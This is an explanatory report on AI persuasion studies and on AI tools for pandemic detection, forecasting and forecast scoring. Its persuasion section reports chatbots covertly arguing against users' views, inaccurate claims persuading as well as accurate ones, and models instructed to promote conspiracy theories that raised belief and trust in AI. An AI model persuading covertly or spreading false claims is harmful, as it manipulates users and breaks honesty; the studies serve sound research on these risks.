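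In another experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Each person they tried to persuade received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Claude raised the average gift by 21.3p compared with the control conversation, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6p.

### Speed and the number of claims

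Coaching could not make the debaters write as much or as fast as the AI, which wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

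The AI's advantage in persuasion looks more like what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence than quality superintelligence. At human speed, it was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after they had studied its methods, which is expert level but not beyond it. In real conversations, however, people will be talking to the faster version.

*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on reducing belief in conspiracy theories, also suggests that AI persuades mainly through information. The AI lost much of its effect when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. It kept its effect when they removed the instruction to persuade and left only the facts. But replies half as long still had at least half the effect, so the effect does not depend on length alone.

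In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

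Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. These points are not comparable with those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which used a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot could argue covertly only when the user raised the topic, and most people do not often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open debate.

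The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

Reaching people is another obstacle. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm said it had sent over 3 million AI campaign texts and started over 35,000 conversations. That is about 12 conversations per 1,000 texts. If each text went to a different person and everyone who talked moved by 12.9 points, the average shift among all recipients would be 0.15 points, falling to about 0.02 after several months.

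Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world, and sees this as a warning about other tasks whose results are hard to check. Part of this gap concerns reach rather than skill, since many people also refuse to talk to human canvassers. But getting people to want a conversation is also a social skill, one that great political organisers have, and the experiments did not test it because they supplied the AI's audience in advance.

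### Cooperation and care over time

Almost all of this evidence comes from encounters that lasted minutes. The eight-week experiment measured opinions about a policy, not whether the chatbot was a good companion or colleague. Schlegel and colleagues point out that studies of emotional and social reasoning often rely on single prompts rather than long conversations. None of the experiments described so far can show whether machines match people at friendship, long negotiations or patient care.

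A long relationship with a chatbot can go wrong in ways that don't show in any single reply. A woman who looks after a parent with dementia might talk to a chatbot every evening for six months. All 180 conversations might be kind and sensible, and she might still be worse off if she stopped calling her friends. To find out whether such relationships leave people worse off, researchers would have to follow people like her for months and compare them with people who had another kind of support.

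The closest evidence is about teamwork, and it is mixed. In the Penn State experiment, human pairs came up with more diverse ideas, and their lead grew over time. At Paglieri and colleagues' simulated conference, the AI agents split over cheating. Neither result provides much evidence about care.

A chatbot is available at any hour and does not get tired or irritable, whereas people often behave worse than they know how to. But today's models remember a person only through added notes or software. It is still unclear how these strengths and this weakness balance out over a year.

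### Feeling, conduct and the definition of ASI

One of the emotional intelligence tests includes a question about what you would think if your boss criticised you after you had finished an important project. The models scored 86% on that test. They could identify which thoughts help people calm down, but the result doesn't suggest that they felt any irritation themselves. A written test measures this kind of understanding, which psychologists call cognitive empathy, but not affective empathy, which means sharing someone's feelings.

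A high score also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A person may know that a crying colleague needs someone to listen and still not listen. An AI's conduct also depends on what its operator wants. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with models that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Compared with participants who heard the truth, those who were misled rated their model as more informative and collaborative and came away with more trust in AI.

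Users' approval is therefore a poor test of whether a machine is treating them well. In the same study, however, an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the case for the conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

A definition of ASI may need to consider only behaviour, as most already do. A system that comforted frightened patients better than the best nurses would meet the social part of such a definition whether or not it felt anything. Some people want a friend who is really glad to see them, which is a reason to value human friends but doesn't show that a machine lacks ability.

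This reply deals with feeling but not conduct, because conduct is behaviour. A system that charmed people for 14 minutes but harmed them over a year would not have matched a good nurse. Showing that a machine has superhuman social skills would require testing it for about as long as the relationships in question last.

### Public health messages

McKee and colleagues expected language models to help write health messages. One test of this is whether AI-written messages can increase public support for health policies. Stanford University's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes experiments in which people read AI-written arguments for policies that included a public smoking ban. The arguments typically raised support by 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with neutral text. Messages by lay people worked about as well.

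That makes AI a cheap source of adequate drafts, but the study did not compare it with a health agency's professional writers. It also measured support for policies, not whether anyone gave up smoking. The effects seemed larger among people already somewhat in favour, but an agency usually most needs to reach the unconvinced.

A chatbot that answers questions might persuade more people, but it would also make more claims that need checking. If it makes 37 claims in a conversation and one in 20 is wrong, the average user hears almost two false statements. At 12 claims, it would make about one false statement in every two conversations. People in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell which claims were false, so the agency would have to catch the errors itself. During an outbreak, it would have to do this while its own guidance kept changing.

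Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to make it little less persuasive. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study of 1,601 Americans in which policy messages moved support by nearly 10 points whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody. Disclosing that the AI is trying to persuade them can have a larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice that disclosed a chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions reduced the chatbot's estimated effect on all 60 British policy issues tested. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. That study dealt with conspiracy beliefs, where evidence may matter more than on a disputed policy, and its warning may also have been less detailed.

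Political distrust is harder to manage. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw the message argued back more. If health advice became a partisan issue, critics could use this tactic to make an agency's chatbot less persuasive without refuting anything it wrote.

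Hackenburg and colleagues tested only human persuaders who were strangers to their audience, and they caution that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust, such as doctors messaging their own patients. A health agency might therefore do better using AI to help those doctors answer questions quickly than having a chatbot answer in their place.

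## How do AI tools for pandemics make predictions?

McKee and colleagues expected AI to be used in a pandemic mainly for prediction, rather than for writing health messages. Predictive tools can find outbreaks, assess new variants, forecast illness and estimate the demand for beds and supplies. *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics* (Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Nature*, defines AI broadly enough to include probability theory and numerical optimisation, so a tool that counts as AI may consist largely of older statistical methods.

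| Tool | Input | Main methods | Output | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection | news, official reports, social media | keyword rules, language processing, classifiers | a list of possible outbreaks | analysts at health agencies |
| Variant assessment | genetic sequences, protein structures | neural networks | variants ranked by their chance of evading immunity | laboratories, vaccine planners |
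| Forecasting | weekly cases or hospital admissions | compartment, statistical and neural models, often combined | a range of likely values for the next few weeks | health agencies, hospitals, the public |
| Demand planning | forecasts, lengths of stay, stocks, staff numbers | arithmetic, simulation, optimisation | beds, staff and supplies needed | hospitals, governments |

### Finding outbreaks in the news

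The World Health Organization leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks were using by the end of 2025, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. The system processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of public online sources. Its software extracts place names from each article and labels it by topic, such as a disease or type of hazard.

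The labels depend on rules that people write. WHO's *Collaboration* calls them lexical rules, meaning that they match particular words in many languages. A simple rule might label an article "unexplained respiratory illness" if "pneumonia" appears within ten words of "unknown cause". Anyone can see why the rule picked an article, but it would miss a report that half a village is coughing and the doctor is baffled. WHO therefore planned to add semantic search, which turns passages into lists of numbers and looks for similar meanings, much as the scoring program for the ten-word creativity test does with single words. Version 2 of EIOS officially launched on 13 October 2025 (EIOS, 2025). WHO had planned to start with a new multilingual interface and release the advanced AI features later.

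Other systems rely more on machine learning. HealthMap, which dates from 2006, gathers news and social media posts in 15 languages, and its users include WHO and the main US and European disease agencies, according to the Computational Epidemiology Lab, which created it. A newer platform, BEACON, passes HealthMap's findings to a large language model that translates them, assigns a threat level and drafts a report. An expert then decides whether to publish the report, according to Boston University's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool*.

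EPIWATCH, from the University of New South Wales, searches for a list of terms, then uses classifiers, which work like a spam filter, to discard irrelevant results. It can find only what its search terms cover. Kolawole, Quigley and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria*, had a native speaker translate 115 of its 435 terms into Nigerian Pidgin, which over 75 million people use. In March 2024, after the change, EPIWATCH produced 112 outbreak reports for Nigeria, compared with a median of 27 for the same month in earlier years. The translation probably explains only part of the increase, since EPIWATCH had already produced 96 reports in March 2022.

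BlueDot, a commercial service, sends alerts at three levels of severity and combines them with flight data, according to *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026). Flight data can help estimate the chance that an infected traveler will reach another place. For example, if 10,000 people a month fly from an affected city to another country and one in 20,000 is infected, the expected number of infected arrivals is 0.5 a month. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. A destination with ten times as many passengers would almost certainly receive a case, so its health agency should prepare first.

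Relevant articles are rare, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the country's disease agency found 425 events in 99,945 articles over five months, or one for every 235 articles. Suppose 400 of 100,000 articles are relevant, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 380 relevant articles and 1,992 irrelevant ones, so only 16% of its alerts would be useful. Analysts would read about 2,400 articles instead of 100,000, but they would miss 20 relevant ones.

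Agencies can also reduce their reading by choosing fewer sources. At Germany's Robert Koch Institute, an officer looks through EIOS every weekday morning and selects events by five criteria, such as the risk of international spread. The officer checks each event against official sources, and staff decide at a daily meeting which ones to report to the government. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) examines two weeks of this work in July 2023. The institute's team reported 20 events and found 16 of them through EIOS, using 56 sources that produced 1,138 articles. Using more than 1,000 sources would have produced 35,546 articles and made detection only slightly faster and more complete.

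### Anticipating variants that may evade immunity

Laboratories read a virus's genetic sequence to find changes that doctors and patients have not noticed and that news reports therefore cannot reveal. They usually need slow experiments to learn whether a change matters, and AI models can help them decide which variants to test first.

EVEscape, which researchers at Harvard Medical School and the University of Oxford introduced in 2023, combines three kinds of information. It uses a neural network trained on the natural variation among related viruses to estimate whether a changed virus would still function. It also considers whether antibodies can reach the changed part of the viral protein, and whether the change is likely to disrupt their binding. A variant ranks high only if it scores well on all three. For example, a change that stops antibodies from binding matters little if it leaves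 the virus unable to spread.

Health agencies can use such rankings to plan surveillance and decide when a vaccine may need updating. *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues, 2026), a report on a WHO forum, also describes a simpler warning system that looks for sequences with unexpectedly many changes. If a virus normally gains two changes a month, a sample taken six months after a reference sample should differ from it by about 12 changes. A difference of 40 would deserve a closer look, though it could be a laboratory error.

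A highly ranked variant may not spread, because spread also depends on people's behaviour, the climate and which infections people have had before, as Kraemer and colleagues point out in their 2025 review. A variant with a modest ability to evade immunity could overtake one that evades it better because it reached a large city at the start of winter. Kraemer and colleagues cite research in which epidemiological data predicted the spread of Covid-19 variants better than evolutionary and immunological data did. They class AI analysis of pathogen genomes as early research, so laboratory tests remain necessary.

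### Compartment models

Once a disease is spreading, hospitals need an estimate of how many people will fall ill. A compartment model divides the population into groups and calculates how many people move between them. The best-known version, SIR, dates from the 1920s and has three groups: susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). In a population of *N* people:

new infections per day = β × I × S/*N*

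recoveries per day = γ × I

Here β (beta) is the number of people each infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ (gamma) is the share of infected people who recover each day. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects in total when everyone is susceptible.

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 100 are infected, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, so an infection lasts ten days on average and the reproduction number is 3. On the first day there are about 30 new infections and 10 recoveries, which leaves 120 people infected. Growth slows as infected people meet more people who are already immune.

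| Share of the town still susceptible | Reproduction number | Daily change in the number infected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | +20% |
| 60% | 1.8 | +8% |
| 33% | 1.0 | none |
| 20% | 0.6 | −4% |

The epidemic peaks when a third of the town is still susceptible, whereas the case-count model, with its fixed weekly growth of 7%, has no peak. A compartment model can also represent a policy. If people halve their contacts, β falls to 0.15 and the initial growth falls from 20% a day to 5%. Kraemer and colleagues think AI may have limited impact on this kind of scenario modelling, because models with an explicit mechanism better capture the effects of interventions.

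People choose the compartments, and statistical software finds the values of β and γ that fit the data. Case counts alone may not determine those values. For example, the worldwide count almost doubled in the last week of 2021. If infections last ten days, that growth implies a reproduction number of almost 2, but if they last five days, it implies only about 1.5. Modellers therefore have to take the length of an infection from other studies. A compartment model fitted in November 2021 would not have predicted the spread of Omicron, because a new variant changes β.

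The basic model ignores how fear and fatigue change people's behaviour. It predicts that the disease would infect over 90% of the imaginary town, but real people would start avoiding one another long before that. Modellers can add compartments to make it more realistic. One model for Europe includes a group of susceptible people who take extra care to avoid infection. SEIR models add a group for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. In SIRS models, recovered people can lose their immunity.

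An agent-based model simulates individuals, each with a home, a job and a set of contacts. Fitting such a model can take weeks because the computer has to run the simulation again and again with different settings. A neural network trained to imitate the simulation's results runs much faster, and Kraemer and colleagues say that methods of this kind could cut the time from weeks to hours. The people who wrote the simulation still supply the disease mechanism.

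### Statistical and neural models

A statistical model can make predictions from patterns in past counts without representing how the disease spreads. ARIMA, a standard method since the 1970s, predicts the next value from recent values, recent changes and its own recent errors. The one-parameter case-count model is related to ARIMA but much simpler.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) also uses a method that bases forecasts on similar episodes in past data. Suppose a country reports 200, 260 and 340 hospital admissions in three successive weeks. The program finds the three-week periods in old data that are closest to those numbers and checks what came next. If the three best matches were followed by 400, 450 and 470 admissions, the forecast would centre on about 440, and the spread among the matches would determine its uncertainty. The method works well as long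 as the current episode resembles an earlier one.

Neural networks can find more complicated patterns, but they need more data. One model in ECDC's collection is a long short-term memory network, which processes a series in order and retains information from earlier steps. Its developers trained it on five years of Covid-19 hospital data from 24 countries, which is at most about 6,200 weekly counts. A large language model is trained on trillions of words.

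One way around the shortage is to train a model on other subjects first. A time-series foundation model learns from hundreds of billions of data points in many fields, then forecasts a disease without special training on it. In early 2025, Kraemer and colleagues wrote that such models were easy to obtain but that nobody had yet used them for epidemic forecasting. ECDC's list of contributed models now includes one, Chronos-2. It can use patterns from one country when forecasting another, but it contains no description of how infections spread. Lau, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) ask in *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* whether one model could learn the principles that different diseases share, and note that traditional epidemic models still cover one pathogen at a time.

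Graph neural networks add connections between places. Each town or region is a node with its own data, such as population and recent cases, and each link represents travel or contact. A rise in one city's cases can raise the forecast for a commuter town before the town reports any. Kraemer and colleagues cite successful forecasts of regional Covid-19 cases with this method, although they describe most work on graph networks as early research.

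All these models have to account for late data. An estimate of the present, called a nowcast, corrects for reports that have not yet arrived. If hospitals usually report 70% of a week's admissions by Wednesday and the total so far is 350, the nowcast is 350/0.7, or 500. Without the correction, the latest week would nearly always look like a decline. But the correction fails if reporting suddenly slows, for instance during a holiday.

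### Combining forecasts in an ensemble

Forecasters often combine models in an ensemble because different models make different mistakes. ECDC's forecasting system, RespiCast, takes the median of the models' predictions at each probability level. The table shows this for three imaginary forecasts of next week's admissions.

| Model | Lower end of 90% interval | Central forecast | Upper end of 90% interval |
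|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment | 300 | 400 | 520 |
| Statistical | 420 | 550 | 800 |
| Neural | 450 | 600 | 700 |
| Ensemble (median) | 420 | 550 | 700 |

If a programming error changed the statistical model's upper end from 800 to 8,000, the median would still be 700, but the mean would jump from about 670 to 3,070. The median does not protect against a mistake that most of the models make. A new variant or a sudden change in behaviour can cause such a mistake, because the models mostly learn from data on the same past events.

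The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes an ensemble forecast of flu hospital admissions through the FluSight project. According to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), 36 groups contributed 46 forecasts on 11 November. The ensemble predicted between 8,300 and 34,400 admissions for the week ending 28 November. The upper figure is about four times the lower one, even though that week was less than three weeks away. In 30 states, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported complete data for the latest week, which CDC says could affect the forecasts.

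The range can be even wider in relative terms when numbers are low. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 1, 2026* (2026) forecasts 310 to 4,200 admissions for a week in mid-April. A single number would not show how uncertain the forecast was, though a hospital planner might find such a wide range frustrating.

### Official systems in 2026

WHO, CDC and ECDC all run systems that mix machine learning with rules, older statistics and human judgment.

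| System | Run by | Rules and older statistics | Machine learning | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIOS | WHO and partners | keyword rules that label articles | semantic search, relevance scores and anomaly alerts, which WHO planned to add | analysts select, check and report events |
| FluSight | CDC | compartment and time-series models | neural models from some teams | 36 groups design their own models |
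| RespiCast | ECDC | compartment, ARIMA and pattern-matching models | neural models from some teams | teams design models, officials interpret forecasts |
| Respiratory season outlook | CDC | past seasons, scenario models | possible within some scenario models | experts estimate how the season will develop |

Many of the models contributed to RespiCast still use older methods. It lists 17 contributed models for Covid-19, not counting the official ensemble and a simple baseline. Judging by their descriptions, eight are compartment models, five are statistical or pattern-matching models, three are neural networks, and one is an ensemble of other teams' projections. The mix is different for flu-like illness, for which one British research group alone contributes several neural models.

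ECDC publishes forecasts for one to four weeks ahead and asks readers to focus on trends, because countries collect their data differently. It also runs a hub for longer-term scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions. The United States has similar forecasting hubs for Covid-19 and for RSV, a virus that is especially dangerous to babies and old people. ACCIDDA, a research centre for disease dynamics, brings together their ensembles and FluSight's in one report.

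Human judgment has its largest role in CDC's outlook for the whole respiratory season. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* (2026) combined experts' estimates with past data and scenario models to assess when hospitals might face the most demand. Experts can account for a new variant or a drop in vaccination that past counts do not reflect, though they can be wrong about both.

### How forecasts are scored

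If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 36 of 40 separate 90% intervals should contain the number that hospitals later report. If only 28 do, the intervals are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. If all 40 do, they may be too wide, although 40 forecasts are too few to be sure. The share of intervals that contain the outcome is called coverage.

A useful score has to reward narrow intervals as well as penalize misses, because forecasts can have good coverage and still be useless for planning a hospital ward. For example, someone who forecast "0 to 1 million admissions" nine times and "1 to 2" the tenth time would almost certainly achieve coverage of exactly 90%.

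The interval score does both. For an interval from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y*:

score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which *y* falls outside the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval. α (alpha) is the probability that the interval leaves out. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each admission between the outcome and the interval adds 2/0.1 = 20 points to the score. Lower scores are better.

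Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% interval of 400 to 700 admissions, another gives 300 to 900, and hospitals report 800. The first forecaster's score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which it missed, or 300 + 20 × 100 = 2,300. The second interval contains the result, so its score is its width, 600. The table gives scores for other outcomes.

| Reported admissions | Score for 400–700 | Score for 300–900 |
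|---|---|---|
| 550 | 300 | 600 |
| 700 | 300 | 600 |
| 715 | 600 | 600 |
| 800 | 2,300 | 600 |
| 950 | 5,300 | 1,600 |

The narrow interval scores better when it contains the outcome, but that advantage disappears once the outcome is 15 admissions outside it. A single week's score is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, so evaluators average the scores over many weeks and places.

Forecasters have a reason to be honest because the penalty is 20 points for each admission by which the outcome misses the interval. Raising the upper end of an interval by one admission always adds one point for width, but it removes 20 points if the outcome is above the interval. The change improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than one in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best expected score comes from leaving a 5% chance above the interval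 and a 5% chance below it. A 90% interval should leave exactly those chances, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating confidence or doubt.

Evaluators usually use a weighted interval score, which combines the error of the central forecast with scores for several prediction intervals, such as 50%, 80% and 95%. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* uses this score for CDC forecasts, and *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) uses it for ECDC forecasts.

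Scores measured in hospital admissions are hard to compare between California and Wyoming because larger states produce larger errors. Evaluators therefore also compare each model with a baseline. RespiCast's baseline uses the latest count as its central forecast and bases its intervals on how much counts have changed in the past. A complicated model that cannot beat such a simple forecast has little to offer a hospital. If a model scores 80 where the baseline scores 100, its relative score is 0.8, and a value above 1 means the baseline did better.

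The score compares forecasts with reported numbers, which may differ from the true ones. If hospitals miss a fifth of their flu patients every week, a model that learns to predict the incomplete count will score well. Its forecasts may be good enough for following a trend, but a hospital that orders beds based on them will have too few.

### From admissions to beds and supplies

To work out how many beds it needs from a forecast of admissions, a hospital also has to estimate how long patients will stay. When admissions are steady, the number of occupied beds is admissions per day multiplied by the average stay in days. A forecast of 400 to 700 admissions a week means 400 to 700 occupied beds if patients stay for seven days, or about 570 to 1,000 if they stay for ten. An error in the expected length of stay can therefore matter as much as an error in the forecast. When admissions are rising,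 occupancy lags behind, so a hospital may keep filling up for some time after admissions peak.

Hospitals can estimate the supplies they need with the same arithmetic. If staff use 12 gowns a day for each of 500 patients, a hospital needs 84,000 gowns for two weeks. Deciding how large a safety margin to buy is harder. Suppose being one gown short does nine times as much harm as having one left over. Another gown is then worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is more than 10%, so the hospital should buy enough to cover demand with 90% probability. Buying enough for the upper end of a 90% interval, which covers demand with 95% probability, makes sense if being one gown short is 19 times as bad as having one left over. People have to judge how bad a shortage would be, because the forecast provides only the probabilities.

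Simulation helps when one shortage affects another. The WHO forum report by Kraemer and colleagues describes models that vary supplies, staff numbers and distances to compare ways of delivering health services. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used such models to show that frequent rapid antigen tests could reduce transmission more than PCR tests done less often, even though PCR tests miss fewer infections.

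As a rough calculation, suppose people are infectious for five days. A PCR test every 14 days that detects 98% of infections would catch about 35% of infected people while they were infectious. An antigen test every three days that detects only 80% would catch about 91%, if its errors were independent from one test to the next. PCR results may also take a day or two to arrive. But the antigen strategy uses nearly five times as many tests, so it works only if the supply is large enough.

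Machine learning can also help people decide where to send scarce supplies. In the United States, researchers used internet searches to estimate vaccine uptake in individual postal areas one to two weeks before the CDC published official figures. Health workers could use these estimates to choose where to send a mobile clinic. Searches are an indirect measure, though, and a news story about side effects could increase them without anyone getting vaccinated.

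Airports have used reinforcement learning to decide which passengers to test when tests were limited. Such a system has to assign most tests to groups with high predicted infection rates but keep some for groups with little data, or it would miss a shift in risk from one group to another. In their 2025 review, Kraemer and colleagues still class reinforcement learning for public health decisions in general as conceptual.

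Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward. Counting infected passengers is easy, but the reward for a system that advised on closing schools would have to specify how many lost school days are worth one avoided hospital admission. An epidemiologist can estimate both quantities, but their relative value is a political and moral question that somebody has to answer before training starts.

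## How accurate have pandemic prediction tools been?

People often confuse three questions about a prediction tool, though the answers can differ: whether it was accurate, whether it beat a simple baseline, and whether anyone acted on it in time. On 25 February 2020, Metabiota, a San Francisco company that tracked epidemics with AI, predicted 127,000 cumulative Covid-19 cases worldwide by 3 March. According to MIT Technology Review, this was about 30,000 too high, which the company considered within its margin of error. But WHO had already counted about 80,000 cases by the day of the forecast, so a prediction of no new cases would have been only about 17,000 too low.

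### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, used the frequency of certain searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The CDC gets this figure from clinics, but Google's estimates came out one to two weeks earlier.

*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes two failures of Google Flu Trends at critical times. In 2009 the system missed the first American wave of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13 it greatly overestimated the size of the flu season and put the peak three weeks late. At one point its estimate was more than double the CDC's. The overestimates began before that winter and occurred in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

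Google picked the 45 search terms, out of 50 million, that best matched 1,152 past data points. With so many candidates, some will match by luck or because they follow the same seasons as flu. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise and fall with flu because both are tied to winter. A model built on such terms partly detects winter, so it is less reliable for an outbreak that starts in spring, as H1N1 did. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which could change what people typed even if the number of ill people stayed the same.

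Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics were too harsh. Most had compared Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, but officials had only preliminary figures at the time, and those contained errors too. Excluding the 2012–13 season, Google's mean squared error was 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures, so its typical error was about 1.6 times as large. In 2012–13, its mean squared error was 33 times as large.

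Kandula and Shaman then combined Google's estimates with CDC's figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than CDC's preliminary figures. The searches therefore contained useful information, even though Google's estimates alone were less accurate than CDC's. Google had already ended the service in 2015, so the correction came too late to be used in it.

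### The first alerts of Covid-19

On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notices leaked online. ProMED, a disease-reporting network still run by human editors, soon passed on the news. Its report, *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), quotes one notice and says that a Chinese reporter had confirmed with the city's health hotline that it was genuine.

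Accounts differ on which system first flagged the coronavirus outbreak. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compared ProMED, HealthMap and PADI-web and found that ProMED was the earliest, one day ahead of the official notification. The Next Web's *AI sent first coronavirus alert but underestimated the danger* describes an Associated Press timeline that puts HealthMap first, at 11:12 pm on 30 December. MIT Technology Review gives the same date for BlueDot's alert and reports that human teams say they also spotted the outbreak that day.

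The order of these alerts matters little because they came within about a day of one another and all came after doctors in Wuhan had recognized the cluster. The software found news of the outbreak, and HealthMap rated its alert only three out of five for seriousness.

BlueDot's alert came about a day before the official notification and, by MIT Technology Review's count, nine days before WHO's public announcement. If infections double every six days and control measures work equally well whenever they start, starting one day earlier would reduce later infections by about 11%, and starting nine days earlier by about 65%. A government gets this benefit only if it acts on an alert about a few dozen unexplained cases of pneumonia, and most such alerts turn out to involve nothing serious.

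Covid-19 is also a famous success, so it is weak evidence of how often such systems work. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* checked HealthMap and WHO's EIOS against 238 outbreaks of seasonal flu in 24 countries. The systems detected only 22 (9.2%) within two weeks of onset. In 15 countries, most EIOS alerts came when the outbreak was more than half over. Seasonal flu is a hard test for systems that rely on news reports, because journalists have little reason to report its arrival.

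South Korea's experience with EIOS looks better. Kim and colleagues report that the country's disease agency found eight events before WHO listed them, on average 20 days earlier. But these eight were about 2% of the events the agency detected, and the average excludes any events that WHO listed first.

### Forecasts of Covid-19 deaths

The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub has a much more complete record, because teams had to submit their forecasts before the outcomes were known. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The baseline repeated the latest weekly count, as RespiCast's does.

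The Hub's ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline. It was the only model that beat the baseline in every state and territory, and its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline. Some were very overconfident, including one whose 95% intervals contained the outcome only 31% of the time.

The best single models had 36% to 37% less error than the baseline, almost as good as the ensemble, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which models those would be. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. A health agency that has to choose one forecast in advance should care more about that consistency than about how often a model ranks first.

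Forecasts were less accurate further into the future. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had roughly three to four times as much. However, the forecasts' advantage over the baseline grew with the number of weeks ahead, at least up to four weeks.

| Average over all states | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
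|---|---|---|
| Baseline's error score | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Best model's error score | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Best model's advantage | 30% | 43% |
| Number of models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

Next week's deaths are usually close to this week's, so a sophisticated model does little better than assuming no change. Over four weeks that assumption becomes much less accurate, so a model's four-week forecast can be more useful than its one-week forecast, even though its errors are larger.

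The forecasts were least accurate during waves, when they were most needed. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in Florida and North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. The intervals for Louisiana and Michigan contained it at least 95% of the time, but only because they were very wide.

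Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on their forecasts at turning points. A model that predicted a surge every week would catch every surge, but it wouldn't help a hospital decide when to open another ward. They also point out that deaths may be easier to forecast than cases or hospital admissions, since people die some time after they fall ill. The Hub's results for deaths may therefore overstate how well the models could forecast the other two.

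### Models for individual patients

Other tools try to predict whether a particular patient has Covid-19 or will become seriously ill, and their record is much worse. In a running review in the *BMJ*, Wynants and colleagues judged most of these models to be at high risk of bias. In 2021, Roberts and colleagues reviewed models based on chest X-rays and CT scans and found none fit for clinical use. A few recurring faults can explain why many of the models had looked excellent in their developers' own tests.

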